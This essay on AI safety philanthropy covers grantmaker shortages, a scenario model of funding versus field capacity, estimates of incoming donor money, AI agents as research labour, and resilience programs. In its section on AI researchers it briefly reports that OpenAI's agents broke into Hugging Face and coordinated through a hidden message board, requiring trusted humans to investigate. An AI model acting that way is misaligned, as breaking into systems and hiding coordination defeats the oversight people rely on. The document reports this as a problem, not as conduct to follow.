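Large grants to proven teams are the quickest way to distribute money, and Coefficient Giving made most of its largest ones (those above $20 million) this year. Redwood Research received about $36.6 million in November 2025, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, and this year's grant is about twice as large. This approach stops working once the proven teams have as much money as they can manage.

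New organisations need founders, and Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, launched in September 2026, invites people to start ambitious AI safety initiatives. It uses talent scouts, a bounty for successful referrals, pitch days and workshops. The grantmaker's AI staff have said that dozens of projects need someone to start them, including a credible scorecard for AI companies and more specialist auditors. It is too early to know how many good founders a call like this can find.

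Managers are scarce as well. Coefficient Giving sometimes hires grantmakers straight from university, but it can take only so many before it needs more experienced people to supervise them. The same is presumably true of its grantees.

Charities can do some preparation before the money arrives. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, raised investment this year to build a supply chain for many more phones. GiveDirectly can expand as it obtains more of these phones, which cost $15 each. An alignment laboratory has nothing equivalent to buy that would let it double in size, except perhaps computing power.

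### Grantmakers

In May 2026, Coefficient Giving's AI teams argued that a shortage of grantmakers was holding back AI safety. They expected a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. If they hired one fewer person, that money would usually go unspent for another year. The teams often hired fewer people than planned, and they extended the deadline for the round then under way because too few people had applied.

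This was a recruitment pitch, but the organisation's record supports it. Between 2024 and 2025 its technical AI safety team tripled its staff and more than tripled its grants. Julian Hazell, a grantmaker there, reported that the distribution of impact per dollar stayed about the same. If the list of opportunities had been fixed and returns logarithmic, the last grants of 2025 would have achieved less than a third as much per dollar as the last grants of 2024. Steady quality would make sense if good proposals had gone unfunded because there were too few staff to review them. However, the grantmakers were rating their own grants, probably before many results were in, and the supply of good proposals was also growing.

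The $30 million overstates what one more grantmaker adds. If the money would otherwise be spent a year later, the grantmaker adds only the benefit of spending it sooner. Suppose a dollar does 20% less good if spent a year later. Spending $30 million a year sooner is then worth about as much as $6 million of extra grants, which is still many times a grantmaker's salary.

One critic replied that it was easy to name five organisations that could each do some good with another $10 million: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. The critic also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires temporary grantmakers who look into organisations for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars. If that method works, Coefficient Giving should be able to copy it, and if it doesn't, the fund may be doing harm.

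Coefficient Giving's side answered that an organisation it likes may still have a funding gap for several reasons:

- The organisation wants money from other funders so that it depends less on one.
- It could do some good with more money, but not enough to clear the funding bar.
- Its needs have grown since its last grant, and staff can't recheck every grantee every few months.
- Its renewal is waiting in a queue.

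Only the last two reasons describe a shortage of grantmakers. An organisation below the bar is a case of ordinary diminishing returns, and hiring more people to read its proposal wouldn't change that. The critic and the grantmaker could therefore agree about the five organisations and still disagree about whether "some good" is good enough. The sum involved, five times $10 million, is also only about 5% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety this year.

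Its staff also explained why they couldn't simply copy the temporary grantmakers, who mostly respond to applications. The new staff would spend much of their time deciding what a field lacks and recruiting a founder to supply it, which takes far more hours per dollar granted.

Since then, the organisation has loosened the limit partly by shortening its investigations and requiring active approval for a typical grant from only one person besides the main investigator. Coefficient Giving says staff time is still its main constraint, but its commitments have grown far faster than its staff could have. Shorter investigations may let more weak grants through, and it will take a few years to find out how many.

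A shortage of grantmakers limits large funders more than it limits a donor who already knows a good project. Coefficient Giving has estimated that the opportunities it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spends on AI safety. Good Ventures is badly placed to fund some of these opportunities, such as political advocacy. So the value of an additional dollar for alignment can differ considerably depending on who gives it.

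### Chuzeville's scenario

In July 2026, PierreChuzeville published a scenario model comparing funding for "strict" AI safety with the field's capacity to use it well. In the model, annual funding rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028 and stays near that level until 2035. The field can use only $0.92 billion well in 2028, and the money it can't yet use adds up to about $20 billion by the end of 2032. Capacity catches up in 2033 and reaches $14.86 billion a year by 2035, more than twice the funding available.

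The year capacity catches up with funding depends mostly on how quickly capacity grows. Chuzeville's figures for 2028 and 2035 imply growth of about 49% a year. The table starts with the same $0.92 billion, holds annual funding at $6.84 billion and changes only the growth rate.

| Growth in capacity per year | Year the field can use all the funding | Unused money by then |
|---|---|---|
| 29% | 2036 | $34 billion |
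| 49% | about 2033 | $22 billion |
| 100% | 2031 | $14 billion |

The middle row is close to Chuzeville's own results. The top row uses the growth rate of a field whose trainees need two years before they can mentor. If all the spending went to people, the middle row would require the field to grow to sixteen times its size in seven years and new mentors to appear almost at once.

The starting level matters less. Chuzeville starts from $0.22 billion in 2025. Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit more in 2026 than the field could use in 2028 under the model, although its definition of the field is wider and its total includes multi-year grants. In 2025, strict AI safety made up about 43% of the wider category. The same share of the roughly $1.6 billion planned for 2026 would be about $0.69 billion. A field that started there and grew by 49% a year could use $6.84 billion in 2032, only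 a year earlier than Chuzeville estimates.

The funding jump depends on two donors. In the model, the OpenAI Foundation gives $3.17 billion a year and Anthropic's founders give $3.68 billion, and both begin giving on this scale in 2028. The foundation's figure looks high. It is for strict AI safety alone, but it is about three times the $1 billion minimum that the foundation plans to spend this year on all its causes.

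The model's date for the founders' gifts may already be outdated. Anthropic has since listed on the stock market at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and KSL values the founders' pledge to give away 80% of their shares at $112 billion, compared with $78.3 billion in the model. Many employees can't sell most of their shares until spring 2027. If large gifts begin that year, the field will be smaller when the money arrives than the model assumes, and the backlog will start sooner.

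Unspent alignment funding complicates the comparison with resilience. Between 2028 and 2032, Chuzeville's funding adds up to about $34 billion, of which the field uses about $14 billion. Under logarithmic returns, counting all $34 billion as spent makes alignment look 2.4 times as crowded as it will be. But donations to ordinary alignment projects in those years will compete with the unspent $20 billion, so they will achieve little unless they pay for something the new donors won't fund or increase how much the field can absorb.

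The same scenario makes money unusually valuable before 2028. A mentor or founder who starts in 2026 can help the field absorb far more money than their own salary. In *Asterisk*'s "What should we do about all this AI money?", Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, makes a similar point about philanthropy in general, arguing that donors who have money now should probably spend it faster because fewer urgent gaps may remain once the larger sums arrive.

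### How much money is coming

Chuzeville was trying to narrow down a much broader estimate. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, added up the OpenAI Foundation's stake ($220 billion), the Anthropic founders' pledges ($90 billion) and money set aside by Anthropic's employees ($60 billion). Spending 10% of this $370 billion a year would mean giving $37 billion. If the companies' valuations doubled and the donors spent 15%, annual giving would approach $100 billion. Ransohoff thinks the number of great organisations is orders of magnitude too small for such sums. Giving $50 billion a year would fund 100 organisations the size of GiveWell.

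The 10% annual giving rate is the most doubtful figure. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford University, said in the Asterisk discussion that in earlier waves of wealth, rich people gave away about 1% to 1.5% a year. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* reports that Nick Allardice, GiveDirectly's chief executive, uses 1.2%. At that rate, $370 billion would produce $4.4 billion a year, about an eighth of Ransohoff's lower figure. If giving to strict AI safety shrank in the same proportion, Chuzeville's $6.84 billion would become $0.82 billion. The field could use all of that in 2028, and there would be no backlog.

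Berger thinks 10% is not a crazy assumption for these donors. He also says that donor-advised funds, which give donors a tax deduction now and let them choose charities later, pay out around 20% a year on average. Reich replied that, despite this average, some funds sit untouched for a lifetime. But he also thinks the estimate could be too low, because people who expect AI to end scarcity within ten or twenty years have a strong reason to give before then. Hughes-Smith (2026), in *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy?*, wouldn't "bet the farm" on the numbers, given billionaires' record on earlier promises, but still expects a lot of new money.

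The value of the pledges is almost as uncertain. Ransohoff valued Anthropic at $900 billion and assumed the founders owned about 13% of it. The pledge reported at the listing implies they own only about 9%, but of a more valuable company. Ransohoff also did not count the 5% of its shares that Anthropic plans to put into a public benefit fund, which would be worth $75 billion at the listing price.

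Share prices can also fall. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One respondent reported an AI model's estimate of 10% and guessed that the true chance was higher. Chen suspects that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who already fund much of the field, are also heavily exposed to AI. TNW points out that if AI companies' share prices fell, so would the money for independent scrutiny of them. One of Chen's respondents wondered whether this might be fine, because funding could be worth much less if AI had stalled.

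AI safety suddenly lost a large funder in 2022. The Future Fund, which drew its money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had greatly increased the funding available that year, and some people had left their jobs to start organisations. FTX collapsed within months. Funding fell back to about its previous level, but more people were now seeking it, so grants became harder to get. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal charity, told KSL that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder.

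The collapse also gives donors who doubt the forecasts a reason to prefer training researchers to founding new institutions. If the expected money never arrives, a trained researcher can still work elsewhere, but a half-built organisation loses most of its value. Donors who trust the forecasts can afford to do both.

Other people reject the premise that good uses for the money are scarce. A commentary in Fortune (2026) notes that 1.8 million American nonprofits already put about $600 billion a year to work. The Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* includes an argument that donors can spend $50 billion a year effectively, and a proposal to pay for new vaccines against diseases of the world's poorest people. These critics are probably right about philanthropy as a whole, and Ransohoff agrees that the existing system could take another $50 billion without much trouble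 if donors found enough projects compelling. But spare capacity elsewhere doesn't help alignment research, because organizations such as food banks can't do that work.

### AI systems as researchers

Anthropic fellows have successfully used AI agents to repair known failures, which suggests that agents might raise the limit without any new staff. If agents take over a share s of a researcher's work and need little supervision, each researcher's output is multiplied by 1 ÷ (1 − s), which is 2.5 when s is 60% and 10 when s is 90%.

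Agents also let a field turn money into research by buying computing power. A field of 1,000 researchers who each cost $300,000 a year can use $300 million a year. If each researcher also directs agents that use $1.5 million of computing a year, the field can use $1.8 billion, about a quarter of Chuzeville's funding for 2028. Coefficient Giving already encourages grantees to ask for larger computing budgets.

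There are several reasons to discount this. The fellows' agents competed only with people who worked for a few hours, and only on failures that people had already defined and could measure. Deciding what to measure is a large part of alignment research, and nobody yet has a reliable test for hidden aims in future systems.

More attempts at the same problem also have diminishing returns, as in Jones's model of recipes. A $1.5 million computing budget will therefore yield less than five times the results of a $300,000 budget, unless the agents keep moving to new problems.

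Someone must also check the agents' work. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating. The agents had coordinated through a hidden message board, and outsiders would have had little reason to trust an investigation done mainly by similar agents, so the work fell to a few people whose judgement they already trusted. As agents do more research, this kind of checking becomes a larger share of the work left for humans, and the number of trusted people may limit how much money the fields can absorb.

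Donors' expectations about automation should also affect which bottleneck they pay to relieve. If a trainee needs two years to become productive and agents will do most of that work by then, money is better spent on computing power or improved methods of checking the agents' work. If automation stalls at well-defined tasks, mentors are worth more, because each researcher they train can direct a team of agents.

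### Resilience programs

If returns to resilience funding are logarithmic, a field with very little funding offers a very high return on the next dollar. Such a field also usually has few people and organisations ready to spend that dollar. Both are true of emergency food. If donors now give about $2 million a year, and the amount the field can spend starts there and grows by 50% a year, it would take about eight years to spend the $100 million that Denkenberger and colleagues wanted mostly spent within a few years.

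The food researchers could probably use more than their present budget right away, since ALLFED had to cut its staff sharply when money ran short. A donor could presumably pay to rehire some of them, so a shortage of people wouldn't limit the use of the first few million dollars. The very high ratios in the 2022 model may apply to that money, but they shouldn't be applied to a whole $50 million grant.

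The limit also varies greatly between programs. A handful of people could order hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of respirators for a stockpile, provided there are warehouses to hold them and factories with spare capacity to make them. Cyberdefence programs can hire experienced people from a large existing industry. The hardest programs to expand quickly are those that need specialists in a subject hardly anyone studies, such as how to feed a country without sunlight.

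However, funders may not need to wait for a new generation of specialists. They can publish a request for proposals, and experts in neighbouring fields can apply. Food scientists already know how to grow bacteria at industrial scale, ventilation engineers know how to clean air, and power engineers know how to protect transformers. On this view, few people work on resilience mainly because nobody has offered to pay for it, and the field will be able to absorb more money soon after somebody does. The same method is harder to use for alignment because fewer neighbouring professions have the right skills, although the new institute for mathematicians is a similar attempt.

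Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants have grown at least fivefold since 2024, which offers some support for this view. A field close to a hard limit couldn't have taken that much without a fall in quality, and Coefficient Giving reports finding many opportunities it is excited about. But these are commitments, and nobody yet knows how quickly or how well the grantees will spend the money.

A request for proposals also needs grantmakers to judge whether a food scientist who has never thought about nuclear war has a useful plan, and often to help reshape it. Coefficient Giving closed one of its requests for AI proposals so that staff could spend more time recruiting founders, because it had not received good applications for many of the gaps it saw. A request works best when the experts exist and the task is easy to describe, which is true of cleaning the air in hospitals but less true of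 planning how to keep a country's institutions working after a war.

In the invented example, a $90 million grant did more good in alignment when resilience could use at most $15 million this year. Such a request would only need to attract enough applications from outside experts to raise that limit to about $22 million for the grant to do equally well in either field.
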